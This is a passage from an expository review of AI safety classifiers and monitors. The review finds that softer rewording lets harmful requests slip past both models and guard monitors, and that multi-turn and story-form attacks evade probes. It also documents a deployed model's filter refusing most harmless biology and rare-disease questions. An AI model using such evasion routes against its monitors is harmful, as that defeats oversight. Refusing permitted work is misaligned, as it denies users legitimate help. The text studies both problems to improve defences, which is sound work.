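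The evidence that medical, legal and financial danger form one category inside the model is fairly good for medicine but weaker for law and finance. Two of the six outside datasets are entirely medical and contain equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes texts, so a probe that detected only medical vocabulary could not separate the two. None of the six is mainly legal or financial. The researchers also did not hold out topics within their own data, for example by training on medicine and testing on law. A probe trained on all the topics at once could have produced similar scores by combining separate medical, legal and financial signals.

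### Toxicity in other languages

Switching languages is a severe test of whether a classifier relies on particular words, because most of the words it saw in training disappear. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, applied this test to sparse autoencoder (SAE) features from Google's Gemma 2 models. For each text, they summed each feature's activity over all tokens and recorded only whether the total exceeded 1. They then trained a linear classifier on the resulting ones and zeros.

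On toxic comments in English, Chinese, French, Spanish and Russian, the classifiers did best when trained and tested in the same language, reaching an F1 above 0.99 in English. Classifiers trained only on English did moderately worse in the other four languages. English swear words can't explain the performance that carried over, but group names might. A feature that responds to mentions of Muslims in English may well respond to them in French too, so a classifier could use that cue in both languages. Ruling this out would require harmless comments about the same groups in each language.

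Gallifant and colleagues also report that classifiers using SAE features outperformed an ordinary probe on tasks including toxicity and jailbreak detection. (A jailbreak is a request phrased so that a model answers what it would otherwise refuse.) The probe used only the last token, while the SAE classifiers used the whole text, so part of their advantage may come from the extra tokens.

### Attacks on computer systems

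Cybersecurity is hard for classifiers that rely on vocabulary, because defenders and attackers write about the same things. Kramár and colleagues therefore trained their probes on both attacks and "hard negatives", which are harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax exploited a software flaw. The training data also included conversations that become malicious over several turns and similar ones that never do.

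They deliberately left other kinds of text out of training. The table gives error rates for a linear probe that averages over all tokens, for the probe they selected, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash instructed to detect attacks.

| Error | Similar texts in training? | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags ordinary short prompts | yes | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flags short hard negatives | yes | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
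| Misses short attacks | yes | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses attacks over several turns | yes | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses attacks in very long prompts | no | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses known jailbreaks | no | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Misses attacks rewritten as stories | no | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe flagged fewer hard negatives than Gemini 2.5 Flash and missed the same share of short attacks, which would be difficult for a classifier that only recognised security vocabulary. The miss rates elsewhere are high partly because the researchers set the thresholds with a rule that counted a false alarm on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

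Averaging scores over the whole prompt explains the results for long prompts more simply than shortcuts do. If 50 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 each score 10 and the rest score zero, the average is about 0.0006, too low to reveal the attack. The selected probe instead takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest. It was trained without long prompts, yet it missed only 3% of the attacks in them, so the evidence was present in the activations and averaging over the whole prompt had obscured it.

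Varied training data also solved this problem. A probe that weights tokens across the whole prompt missed 88% of long attacks when trained on short texts, but only 1.3% when its training included long prompts, at 22 times the training cost. This is the only direct test of added variety in the paper's main results. There is no comparison with a probe trained without hard negatives, so it is unknown how much they helped.

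A classifier in daily use must also avoid blocking ordinary conversations. Anthropic trains its classifiers for weapons-related requests on synthetic texts, which a language model writes to fit a "constitution", a set of rules about what is harmful and what is harmless. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from the Claude chatbot, or about 19 additional refusals.

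Its successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), runs a linear probe on all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage. That stage combines a probe with a separate fine-tuned language model and judges each reply together with the prompt that led to it. In a trial, the system flagged 0.05% of real traffic.

Both rates are low, but most conversations with Claude have nothing to do with weapons or dangerous biology. If questions about virology made up 0.1% of traffic, a system that flagged half of them and nothing else would also flag 0.05% of traffic. The improvement can't be attributed to the training data, because Cunningham and colleagues also changed the underlying models and the design of the system.

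### Harm and refusal inside the model

So far the evidence for a harm pattern in the activations has been indirect. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for it directly in three chat models from the Llama and Qwen families. Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, so harm and refusal nearly always occur together, which makes harm hard to isolate. The researchers therefore used the exceptions, which were harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

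Chat software adds a few fixed marker tokens after the user's text. At the last token of the user's text, the exceptions mostly lay on the side that matched their content, so harmless requests that the model refused were closer to other harmless requests. At the last marker token, the exceptions lay on the side that matched the model's response.

The researchers then defined a harmfulness direction at the first of these positions as a difference between averages:

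v_harm = mean(h | harmful) − mean(h | harmless)

They defined a refusal direction at the second position in the same way, using refused and accepted requests. To test whether the two directions do different things, they appended a question to each request asking whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding v_harm to the activations for a harmless request tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because changing the activations changed the model's answer about harm.

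However, the directions share the weakness of paired datasets. The ordinary harmless requests came from Alpaca and the harmful ones from collections such as AdvBench, so v_harm may reflect differences between sources as well as harm. The refused harmless requests reduce this concern somewhat, since they came from XSTest and still fell on the harmless side despite their alarming words. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged many such prompts. If the last token the probes read was a marker token, they may have detected the model's tendency to refuse.

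Zhao and colleagues built a monitor, Latent Guard, that compares a request's activations with the averages for 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. It correctly identified 42% to 75% of harmful requests that had got past the models through persuasive wording, compared with 0% to 18% for Llama Guard 3. Latent Guard did worse than Llama Guard 3 in some other tests, such as jailbreak templates used on Qwen2 (54% against 91%).

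They also found that the harmfulness direction varies more between categories of risk than the refusal direction does, which qualifies the idea of one shared harmfulness direction. A single linear probe can still detect several kinds of harm if its weights have a positive dot product with each of their directions. But this may not hold for a kind of harm missing from the training data, which is a reason to vary the harmful examples by topic as well as phrasing.

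### Do monitors track harm or refusal?

A monitor adds protection only when it catches a request that the model would have answered. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested this with 647 harmful requests, each worded indirectly, directly and bluntly. Gemma 4 31B, a Google chat model, answered 340 of the indirect versions at least once in eight attempts, but only 12 of the blunt ones. The model refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer wording. For 86% of these requests, two automated graders both judged at least one answer harmful.

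All seven monitors did better on requests that the model refused than on those it answered. With thresholds set to flag 1% of ordinary chat prompts, Karne's own version of Latent Guard caught 66% of the indirect requests that the model refused and 24% of those it answered. The monitors did worse on answered requests because softer wording changed the model's activations. When a blunt request was reworded more softly and the model answered it, its reading along the harmfulness direction fell by an average of 3.8 standard deviations, based on the spread for ordinary prompts. Softer wording also lowered the reading for refusal, even though harm and refusal may have separate directions, as Zhao and colleagues found.

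The monitors and Gemma all seem to treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. This explains the gap better than the idea that the monitors detect Gemma's tendency to refuse, because four of the seven were guard models with access only to the text, not to Gemma's activations, and they showed the same gap. For Llama Guard 3, the figures on indirect requests were 26% and 4%.

Karne tested this on the guard model Qwen3Guard by computing the average change in its activations when indirect requests are reworded bluntly. Adding half of that change to the model's activations on indirect requests raised the share flagged from 26% to 91%, with the text unchanged. The same procedure raised it to 70% when the change was computed from harmless requests.

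The paper's follow-up training experiment is its most useful part for the argument from varied data. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on several mixtures and reset the threshold each time to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. The first results column in the table covers only indirect requests that Gemma answers, none of which appeared in the training mixtures in any wording.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful, indirect: caught | Harmless, indirect: flagged | XSTest safe prompts: flagged | Harmful, 24 other benchmarks: caught |
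|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful in original wording, ordinary harmless | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful in three wordings, ordinary harmless | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus OR-Bench prompts | 91% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 44% |
| Both in three wordings, plus harmless requests with alarming words* | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

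*With a penalty for changing the original guard's scores on harmless texts.

When indirect wording occurred only in harmful training requests, the guard learned to flag it. Once harmless requests had the same range of wordings, most of those false alarms disappeared, and the guard still caught 89% of the harmful requests. Karne's explanation is that "a style that appears under one label only becomes a shortcut". The table of invented counts illustrates the same point.

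The OR-Bench result shows that more data can also make a guard worse. The OR-Bench prompts are harmless, indirect and close to dangerous subjects, and persuasive attacks are worded in much the same way. Adding these prompts erased all of the guard's gain on the other benchmarks. When they were added without the three wordings to counteract them, the share of answered requests that the guard caught fell to 4%.

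The 89% overstates the general benefit, because the same rewriting procedure produced both the training and the test requests. The rise from 44% to 55% on other benchmarks is a fairer measure of what the guard learned. Karne did not fine-tune any probes, so the experiment doesn't show whether probes would have improved as much.

### Failures that remain

Classifiers still make crude mistakes after training on varied data. Defenders of this view have to explain these mistakes, and some fit the view well. McKenzie and colleagues' probe classified a question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but no longer did so when they removed the word "emergency". That word was one of the best predictors of high stakes in their training data. A classifier given only the words in that data reached 88.9% accuracy. The paired situations had weakened the link between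 word and label but had not removed it.

Other failures are harder to explain by a lack of varied data. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on attacks spread over several turns, with matching harmless conversations, and their selected probe still missed 26% of new attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed half as many, so the conversations contained evidence that the probe did not use. Perhaps the synthetic conversations were too much alike, in which case more data would help. Or a probe that relies on ten-token windows may be poorly suited to a threat that builds up gradually, and more data would not change that.

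In Karne's experiment, fine-tuning raised the share of safe XSTest prompts that the guard flagged from 0.4% to at least 8% with every mixture in the table except the last. That mixture paired alarming words with harmless requests, and the guard still flagged 4.8%. The pairing helped because Karne knew which cue to look for. Balancing cues one at a time isn't enough either. If nurses and "how to" are each equally common under both labels but occur together only in harmful requests, the combination predicts harm perfectly, and a language model's activations may well represent it. Ten cues that are each present or absent give 1,024 combinations, and every one would need examples with both labels.

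Developers can instead add examples from the place where the classifier will work. McKenzie and colleagues found that 32 such examples improved their probe, and that with more it outperformed the best prompted model. This is useful in practice, but it doesn't settle what the probe learned. The new examples came from the same datasets as the test texts, so the probe could have learned the surface cues of those datasets. If the view is right, adding sources should also reduce errors on sources that the classifier has never seen. If errors fall only on the added sources, the classifier has learned the surface cues of those sources and not the category.

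## The view that a cue is spurious only relative to what the classifier is for

Both views so far assume that someone can say which features belong to the category and which merely accompany it. In the table of invented requests, it was stipulated that nurses were a cue and that one pattern in the activations was harm. Real data don't come with such labels. Ramponi and Tonelli's annotators disagreed about which words a hate-speech classifier should ignore, and hiding the names of groups usually lowered accuracy even on unfamiliar platforms. On a third view, such disputes have no general answer, because whether a cue is spurious depends on the rule the classifier is used to enforce, and how much error is acceptable depends on the consequences of its mistakes.

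### A definition that rules out every word

The theoretical debate starts from a much stricter position. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in a language understanding task no single word should carry information about the label. A word such as "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic film review, so a competent reader never judges by it alone. The evidence must therefore lie in how the words combine. If "amazing" predicts praise in a dataset, a model can score well without working out the combination, and its score overstates what it understands. They call a task without such hints a competency problem. For two classes, the condition is

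P(y = 1 | xᵢ = 1) = 0.5 for every word i

where y is the label and xᵢ is 1 if the text contains word i. Any departure from one half makes the correlation spurious, whatever the word means. Ravuru and Srivastava's inequality, discussed earlier, expresses much the same idea but compares the word with the overall rate of the label.

Gardner and colleagues also explain why real datasets violate this condition. They imagine a collector who draws texts from a balanced source. Whenever a text contains word i and has label 0, the collector rejects it with probability r. Of every two texts with the word, the one with label 1 always stays and the other stays with probability 1 − r, so the share with label 1 is

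P(y = 1 | xᵢ = 1) = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

In the invented biology data, "pathogen" occurred in 600 harmful texts and 10 harmless ones. A collector would get those numbers by rejecting 98.3% of the harmless texts that contained the word. Collecting more texts in the same way would not help, because the size of the dataset doesn't appear in the formula. It only makes the bias easier to detect, as their test statistic shows:

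z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

Here p̂ is the observed share with label 1 among the n texts that contain the word. If a word appears in 100 texts and 53% of them have label 1, z is 0.6, which could easily be chance. If another word appears in 10,000 texts with the same share, z is 6, above the cutoff of about 5 that their method implies for testing 28,000 words at once. PMI would give both words the same score.

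They applied the test to a well-known dataset of sentence pairs and found that even "for", "to" and "near" predicted a label. They then took a model trained on those data and gave it single words as input. The average probability it gave to a word's associated label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for words with a high z than for words with a low z. On a second dataset the difference was only about 2 points.

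This is a good way to audit a dataset, but it doesn't work as a definition of spuriousness for sensitive content. A slur is often the offence itself, and anyone who wants a recipe for the nerve agent sarin has to name or describe it. To satisfy the condition, a developer would have to add harmless texts about sarin until they made up half of all the texts that mention it. The word alone would then not be evidence of harm in the training data, so the classifier might miss short requests that contain little other evidence.

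Gardner and colleagues accept that relying on "amazing" is useful if the aim is to sort film reviews accurately, and they call the word a distraction only if the aim is to test understanding. Their definition therefore depends on a purpose, which differs from that of a platform that moderates comments. The balanced data are still valuable for testing such a platform's classifier, because they show whether it can tell a slur used as an insult from one that a victim quotes in a complaint.

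### When informativeness and relevance come apart

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) replies to this argument by separating two properties. A word is informative if its presence changes the probability of the label. The label is invariant to a word if replacing the word would not change the correct label. He shows with a toy grammar that either property can hold without the other.

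The grammar produces restaurant reviews with three parts: a dish, a linking verb that may be negated, and an adjective. The sentiment depends on the verb and the adjective and never on the dish. Suppose the reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi. The four combinations then have these probabilities:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

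With α = 0.6, 80% of the pizza reviews are positive, so the word "pizza" helps predict sentiment, but replacing it with "sushi" in a review leaves the sentiment unchanged. This is a classic spurious correlation, and it fails when the classifier is applied to reviews by people who prefer sushi, for whom α is negative.

The opposite case involves negation. Suppose half the positive reviews contain "is delicious" and half "isn't disgusting", while half the negative ones contain "is disgusting" and half "isn't delicious". "Delicious" and "isn't" each occur equally often in positive and negative reviews, so neither word predicts the label on its own. But deleting "isn't" reverses the sentiment of every review that contains it. Someone who only counted words would conclude that both are irrelevant, even though the two together determine the label.

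For every word in this grammar to be uninformative, α must be zero and negation must be exactly as common as its absence in both classes. A realistic grammar would need far more such coincidences, so almost every word in a real dataset will correlate with the label to some degree. Eisenstein concludes that nobody can define spuriousness without knowing something about the task. He advises developers to focus on cues that are informative even though the label is invariant to them. Such cues are fragile because word frequencies vary between settings much more than word meanings do.

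This view gives sensible answers for many cues in sensitive content. In a request for instructions to make sarin, replacing "sarin" with "soap" changes the correct label, so the name is real evidence. In a sexist tweet about a commentator, replacing "commentator" with "plumber" leaves the tweet sexist, so the correlation between "commentator" and sexism is spurious. Procedure cues such as "how to" look harmless but can also be real evidence. "How to make sarin" and "who first made sarin" both contain "sarin", and the opening phrase separates a request for instructions from a question about history.

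The criterion gives no single answer for the names of groups, because the result depends on the replacement. A hateful sentence about Muslims stays hateful if an editor changes "Muslims" to "Hindus", but not if the editor changes it to "mosquitoes". Eisenstein's toy grammar avoids this problem because he decides in advance what the label depends on. For a real classifier, only the written policy can decide this. Under a policy against attacks on religious groups, it matters that a text names such a group, but not which one.

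### Needed but not enough

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, define two probabilities that help describe cues that affect the correct label but do not determine it alone. The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if something else replaced the feature, in a text that has both the feature and the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, in a text that has neither. A classifier should ignore a feature if both probabilities are low. If necessity is high and sufficiency is low, it should use the feature, but only together with the rest of the text.

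The table applies these ideas to sensitive content. The entries are judgements based on the rule in each row, and nobody has measured them.

| Feature | Rule | Would replacing it change the correct label? | Would adding it create the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Commentator" | No sexist posts | No | No |
| "Sarin" | No instructions for making weapons | Usually, in requests that name it | No |
| Name of a religious group | No attacks on religious groups | Only if the replacement isn't a group | No |
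| A slur | No attacks on people | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| The same slur | This word may not appear | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows concern the same word. A keyword list is a perfect classifier under a rule that bans the word outright, but under a rule against attacks it would wrongly block a victim who reports what someone called her.

The distinction also affects testing. To check whether a classifier ignores "commentator", a tester can replace the word and see whether the verdict stays the same. Replacing "sarin" ought to change the verdict, so the tester has to keep the word and alter the rest of the text, which can make the result misleading. Joshi and colleagues tested a language model on sentence pairs that share most of their words although one sentence doesn't follow from the other. It got 93.6% right when the pairs came from the same collection as its training data and 56.2% on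 a purpose-built set. That set used grammar that was rare in training, such as sentences beginning with "probably", so reliance on shared words doesn't fully explain the lower score.

### A role cue that belongs to the category

Most of the role cues discussed so far have caused errors, but a lawyer's involvement is a clear exception when a classifier is looking for legally privileged documents. When a company has to hand over documents in a lawsuit, it may withhold legal advice and litigation strategy, and its lawyers must find this material among huge numbers of files. *An Empirical Study of the Application of Machine Learning and Keyword Terms* (Gronvall and Keeling, 2019) describes how reviewers use keyword searches and trained classifiers to find it. Attorney-client privilege protects communication between a client and a lawyer, so a lawyer's participation is part of the definition.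 If an accountant had given the same advice, the document would not normally be protected.

Reviewers therefore have good reason to search for role words. According to *CNN Application in Detection of Privileged Documents in Legal Document Review* (2021), "Legal", "Attorney", "Privilege" and "Counsel" are popular search terms across different legal matters. Unlike "football" in the sexism data, these words should remain useful when the company and the subject of the dispute change.

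The word "attorney" is still only a sign of the fact that matters. Suppose a company adds a footer to every e-mail telling unintended recipients to contact its attorney. The word then appears in invitations to lunch, while advice from a lawyer who signs with her first name may not contain it. Someone may also copy a lawyer into a conversation that is only about business. A classifier that relies on the word alone will get all of these wrong, even though the lawyer's role is a legitimate feature. One remedy is to find candidates with keywords and then have a trained classifier examine them, as *CNN Application in Detection of Privileged Documents in Legal Document Review* does with a neural network.

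Sensitivity review of government records raises the same issue in a different form. At least ninety countries have freedom of information laws, according to *The FACTS of Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review* (2019), and officials have to check documents by hand for sensitive information before releasing them. McDonald, Macdonald and colleagues began work on classifying British records automatically in *Towards a Classifier for Digital Sensitivity Review* (2014). They dealt with two reasons for withholding a document, personal information and possible damage to international relations. The collection used in this line of work has 3,801 documents, of which 502 (13.2%) are sensitive, according to *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* (2020). A program that marked every document as safe would be 86.8% accurate on this collection but would miss every sensitive document.

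*SARA* (2024) describes a feature that the researchers added on purpose, a risk score for the countries a document mentions. A diplomat's rude remark may seriously harm relations with one government and not with another, so changing the country can change the correct decision. In hate speech detection, swapping one group for another should not change the decision. A fairness test designed for hate speech would therefore count the country score as a defect, although here it reflects what the reviewers have to decide.

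Some of the relevant information is outside the text. *Archives and AI* (2021) reports Moss's argument that a document's subject doesn't settle whether it is sensitive, because much depends on the context in which people produced and use it. An ambassador's frank opinion of a foreign minister may be damaging while the minister is in office and harmless sixty years later. The words are the same in both cases, so a classifier given only the words can't get both right.

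Wording can also be proper evidence. American agencies may withhold internal discussion that precedes a decision, under the deliberative process privilege. A phrase such as "I recommend" is plausible evidence of such discussion, though it also appears in unrelated text such as restaurant reviews. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (2026) describes this privilege as a more complex problem than the British exemptions and reports that in earlier work ChatGPT did no better on it than traditional text classifiers.

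### How purpose sets the tolerable error

Even when people agree on the category, they may need different thresholds. If a classifier gives a text the probability p of being harmful, flagging it reduces the expected cost when p × (cost of a miss) is greater than (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). This means flagging whenever

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

where C_false is the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 99 times as bad, it is 0.01. Privilege review has a system built on this reasoning, called MINECORE. As *An Empirical Study on Transfer Learning for Privilege Review* (2021) explains, it combines manual and automatic review so as to minimise the cost of reviewing documents together with the cost of misclassifying them.

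The biology filter that O'Brien and colleagues used on training data had a very low threshold. Its first stage, the keyword list described earlier, caught 98% of the hazardous documents in their test, and 58% of what it flagged was hazardous. Given the size of the test set, these figures imply that it flagged about 53% of the harmless documents, most of which were biology papers or rewritten versions of them.

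The lower figure of 44% needs caution because the web pages added to that test came from documents the list had already flagged, so every harmless page among them was bound to count as an error. The list flagged 8.4% of all documents in the web text used for most of the training, so its false-positive rate there can't be more than about 8.4%, compared with 53% among biology papers.

The second-stage classifier removed a document if any part of it scored above 0.0105. If the scores were accurate probabilities, this threshold would make sense for someone who thought a miss about 94 times as bad as a false alarm. O'Brien and colleagues chose it to remove about 5% of the data for the final stage of training, rather than calculating it from how bad each error would be. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed 2%.

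They did not measure the filter's errors on the actual training data, because labelling enough documents would have been too much work, but they think its false-positive rate is probably high. Their random samples of removed documents support this. The samples include a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, and a forum question about protecting software from copying, which contains no biology. The first two suggest that the classifier had learned the topic of epidemics as well as dangerous biology.

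The errors seem to have done little harm when the classifier was used to filter training data. The language model trained on filtered data averaged 57.9% on four tests of general ability, compared with 56.1% for the model trained on unfiltered data. On questions about hazardous biology, it averaged 30.4%, compared with 39.7%. Averages over such broad tests could hide a loss in a narrow field such as epidemiology. But no user is refused an answer when a training filter discards a basketball article, and the remaining data probably cover the same facts.

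O'Brien and colleagues kept terms as general as "bioinformatics", but Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) removed keywords like these from a cybersecurity filter built at Cisco. To estimate how many prompts in public training datasets were about cybersecurity, they started with 795 keywords and dropped 17 that caused too many false positives, including "sandbox", "policy", "secure" and "DOS" (*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*).

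The difference follows from the two aims. Weerawardhena and colleagues weren't blocking anything, so missing a prompt was no worse than wrongly counting one. Either error shifts the estimate by one, and a cautious list would only have inflated it. Even the shortened list matched 37,451 prompts in one large dataset, which a second-stage classifier reduced to an estimated 8,555. One of their examples of cybersecurity content is a prompt asking for a poem in which security controls guard a fortress. Counting it is reasonable in a survey of topics, but blocking it would be an obvious mistake in a filter against hacking.

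### Claude Fable 5's biology filter

The most public dispute over a cautious filter concerns Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Separate classifiers monitor its conversations, and when one fires, the request goes to a less capable model. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch because it believed the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. The broad filter allowed the company to release the model for other uses without waiting for a more precise filter.

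*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small, informal test from the first days after the launch, put 120 harmless multiple-choice questions to the model, 15 from each of eight subjects. The filter blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but only 11 of the 15 on virology. It blocked none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. The test clearly shows that the filter reacted to the subject, but not that school biology was more likely than virology to trigger it. A gap of four questions in samples of 15 could well be chance, and the questions were the first 15 in each subject's file, not a random selection.

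Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on 12 June because of American export controls and restored it on 1 July. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published the day before the model came back, explains what Anthropic calls a safety margin. The company sets its classifiers to fire on requests it knows are probably harmless, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through. It had made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. That explanation concerned the filter for cyberattacks, but the company's August post on biology uses the same idea.

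Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues give the best outside measurements in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (July 2026). They ran the model on eight sets of medical questions and counted refusals separately from wrong answers. On RareBench, which lists a patient's symptoms and asks for likely rare diseases, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases (99.4%). On MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions, it refused 222 of 1,273 (17.4%). Two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused none of the RareBench cases and at most 0.4% of the MedQA questions.

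About 92% of the MedQA refusals came from the part of the examination that tests basic science, which made up only 45% of the questions the model answered. The model therefore refused about 30% of the basic-science questions, such as how a receptor works, and about 3% of the clinical ones, such as how to treat a patient.

Okonkwo and colleagues then repeated the refused RareBench cases with plainer wording that no longer described the model as a clinical decision support system. The model answered 104 of the 1,115 cases, or 9.3%. It still refused 99.7% of the 624 cases from one source, whose refused cases were mostly severe inherited disorders of metabolism. It refused only 48.8% of the 82 cases from another source, and those it answered were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults. Okonkwo and colleagues attribute these rates to the original wording, but they must come from the repeat, because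 the group sizes add up to 1,115 and the answered cases to 104. Neither kind of patient presents any danger, so the filter must have been reacting to something other than harm, possibly the biochemical vocabulary of metabolic disease.

The paper leaves open whether Anthropic's biology classifier caused these refusals. Its authors were doubtful because refused requests did not go to another model, although Anthropic had said they would, and because the questions did not resemble the dangerous research the classifier was supposed to catch. Anthropic's later statements largely resolve both doubts. Its help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, explains that customers who connect through the API have to set up this rerouting themselves. And if the company had blocked almost all biology on purpose, one would expect refusals of ordinary biology questions.

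In early August Anthropic replaced the classifier. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail, and trained the new version on data produced from those rules. Anthropic reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. That figure includes justified fallbacks, so it isn't a false-positive rate. The company also says the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no figure for how much the classifier misses.

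By September, Anthropic was listing biology among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates, again without giving a number. The claim appears in an explanation of why customers pay for some blocked requests, and it compares biology only with the company's other filters. It also depends on what counts as a false positive. The filter still blocks much of virology, toxicology and drug design, because Anthropic regards these as dual-use. A pharmacologist who can't get help with a new painkiller would call that a false positive, but under Anthropic's rule the filter has worked correctly.

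### A cautious threshold or a shortcut?

Anthropic's account and the shortcut explanation predict the same thing at launch, which is that the filter blocks nearly all biology. In one case the classifier can tell dangerous biology from ordinary biology, and the company has set the threshold so low that both exceed it. In the other, the classifier has only learned to recognise biology. To separate the two, a tester needs the scores behind the verdicts and has to compare harmful biology with harmless biology:

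AUC within biology = P(score of a harmful biology request > score of a harmless biology request)

A value near 1 would support Anthropic's account, and a value near 0.5 would mean that the filter merely detects the topic.

The harmless requests used for comparison must also be about biology. Suppose a tester compares harmful biology requests with 1,000 harmless requests, of which 900 have nothing to do with biology. A detector that responds only to topic ranks every harmful request above those 900 and does no better than chance against the other 100. Its AUC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, an excellent score for a detector that cannot distinguish harmful biology requests from harmless ones.

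The practical difference appears when the operator raises the threshold. The table shows two hypothetical filters that each flag 950 of 1,000 harmless biology requests at first. The operator then raises both thresholds until these false alarms fall by 85%.

| Filter | Harmless biology flagged, before and after | Harmful biology flagged (of 100), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks requests by danger | 950 → 143 | 100 → 95 |
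| Detects only the topic | 950 → 143 | 95 → 14 |

The first filter inconvenienced users because it was set cautiously, and the company could relax it safely, whereas the second had no safe setting other than blocking the whole subject. We can't tell from the August revision which of these the launch filter resembled, because Anthropic retrained the classifier and did not simply move the threshold. If the new version blocks 85% less while still catching dangerous requests, it ranks biology requests well, but the old one may not have done so. Anthropic says the new classifier distinguishes harmless from dual-use queries more finely, which suggests that the ranking did improve.

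A filter could do well on this test and still rely on a shortcut. If the harmful requests in the test were all laboratory protocols and the harmless ones were all school questions, a filter could rank them correctly just by recognising protocols. To rule this out, the tester would also need to include harmless protocols and harmful requests in casual language.

Members of the public can't run the test, because they see whether the system blocked a request but not its score. They can compare the share of harmful requests it blocks with the share of harmless ones, which gives the result at a single threshold. At launch this comparison would have shown almost nothing, as both shares were probably close to 100%. It would be more informative now that most ordinary biology requests get through. But an outsider would have to assemble a set of dangerous biology requests, and Anthropic could change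 the filter during the experiment.

Government testers are better placed to run the test. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested Fable 5's safeguards before its return in July. Anthropic has also promised selected government partners early access to future models and their safeguards, but doesn't say whether that includes the classifiers' scores. If it does, those partners could do so, provided they also have suitable harmful and harmless requests.

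## Does accuracy survive a change of data source?

Most published scores for these classifiers come from a random split, in which the developer shuffles the labelled texts, trains on most of them and tests on the rest. In five-fold cross-validation, a common version, the developer divides the texts into five parts and trains five times, testing each time on the part left out. These tests reveal when a classifier has only memorised its training texts, but not when it relies on shortcuts, because shuffling gives the training and test sets roughly the same mixture of sources and therefore the same cues in similar proportions.

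Suppose all 1,000 messages in one of the harmful collections end with the same footer. A random split puts about 800 of them in the training set and 200 in the test set. A classifier that has learned only the footer will flag all 200, however often the developer reshuffles the texts.

Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing splits the data by source instead. With K datasets D₁ to D_K, the researcher trains K classifiers:

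LODOᵢ = score on Dᵢ of the classifier trained on every dataset except Dᵢ

When the researcher leaves the collection with the footer out of the training data, the classifier can't learn the footer and has to recognise all 1,000 messages by other features. If it scores much lower than it did under a random split, part of the earlier score depended on familiarity with the source. Shortcuts are one possible reason, but the new source may also contain harder texts, unfamiliar kinds of harm, or labels that follow a different definition.

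### Earlier tests on hate speech and depression

*Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2019) re-examined two systems with published F1 scores of 93 and 94. Both used the Waseem and Hovy tweets, whose topic words and uneven authorship were discussed earlier, and both scores depended on leaks between training and test data. Badjatiya and colleagues had computed their word features from the whole labelled dataset, including the test tweets. Agrawal and Awekar had tripled the hateful tweets to balance the classes before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet appeared in both the training and test sets.

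Arango and colleagues put the overlap from this tripling at 38%, which is the chance that a tweet's three copies end up on both sides of an 85–15 split (1 − 0.85³ − 0.15³). That figure understates the leak, because each copy in the test set had about a 98% chance (1 − 0.15²) of having at least one of the other two in the training set. A program that only checked whether a test tweet was also in the training set would have found nearly all the hateful ones.

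They then fixed the leaks and made the test harder in two ways:

| Test | Badjatiya and colleagues' system | Agrawal and Awekar's system |
|---|---|---|
| Original method, repeated | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| Leak removed | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| Leak removed, no author in both halves | 43.9 | 34.9 |
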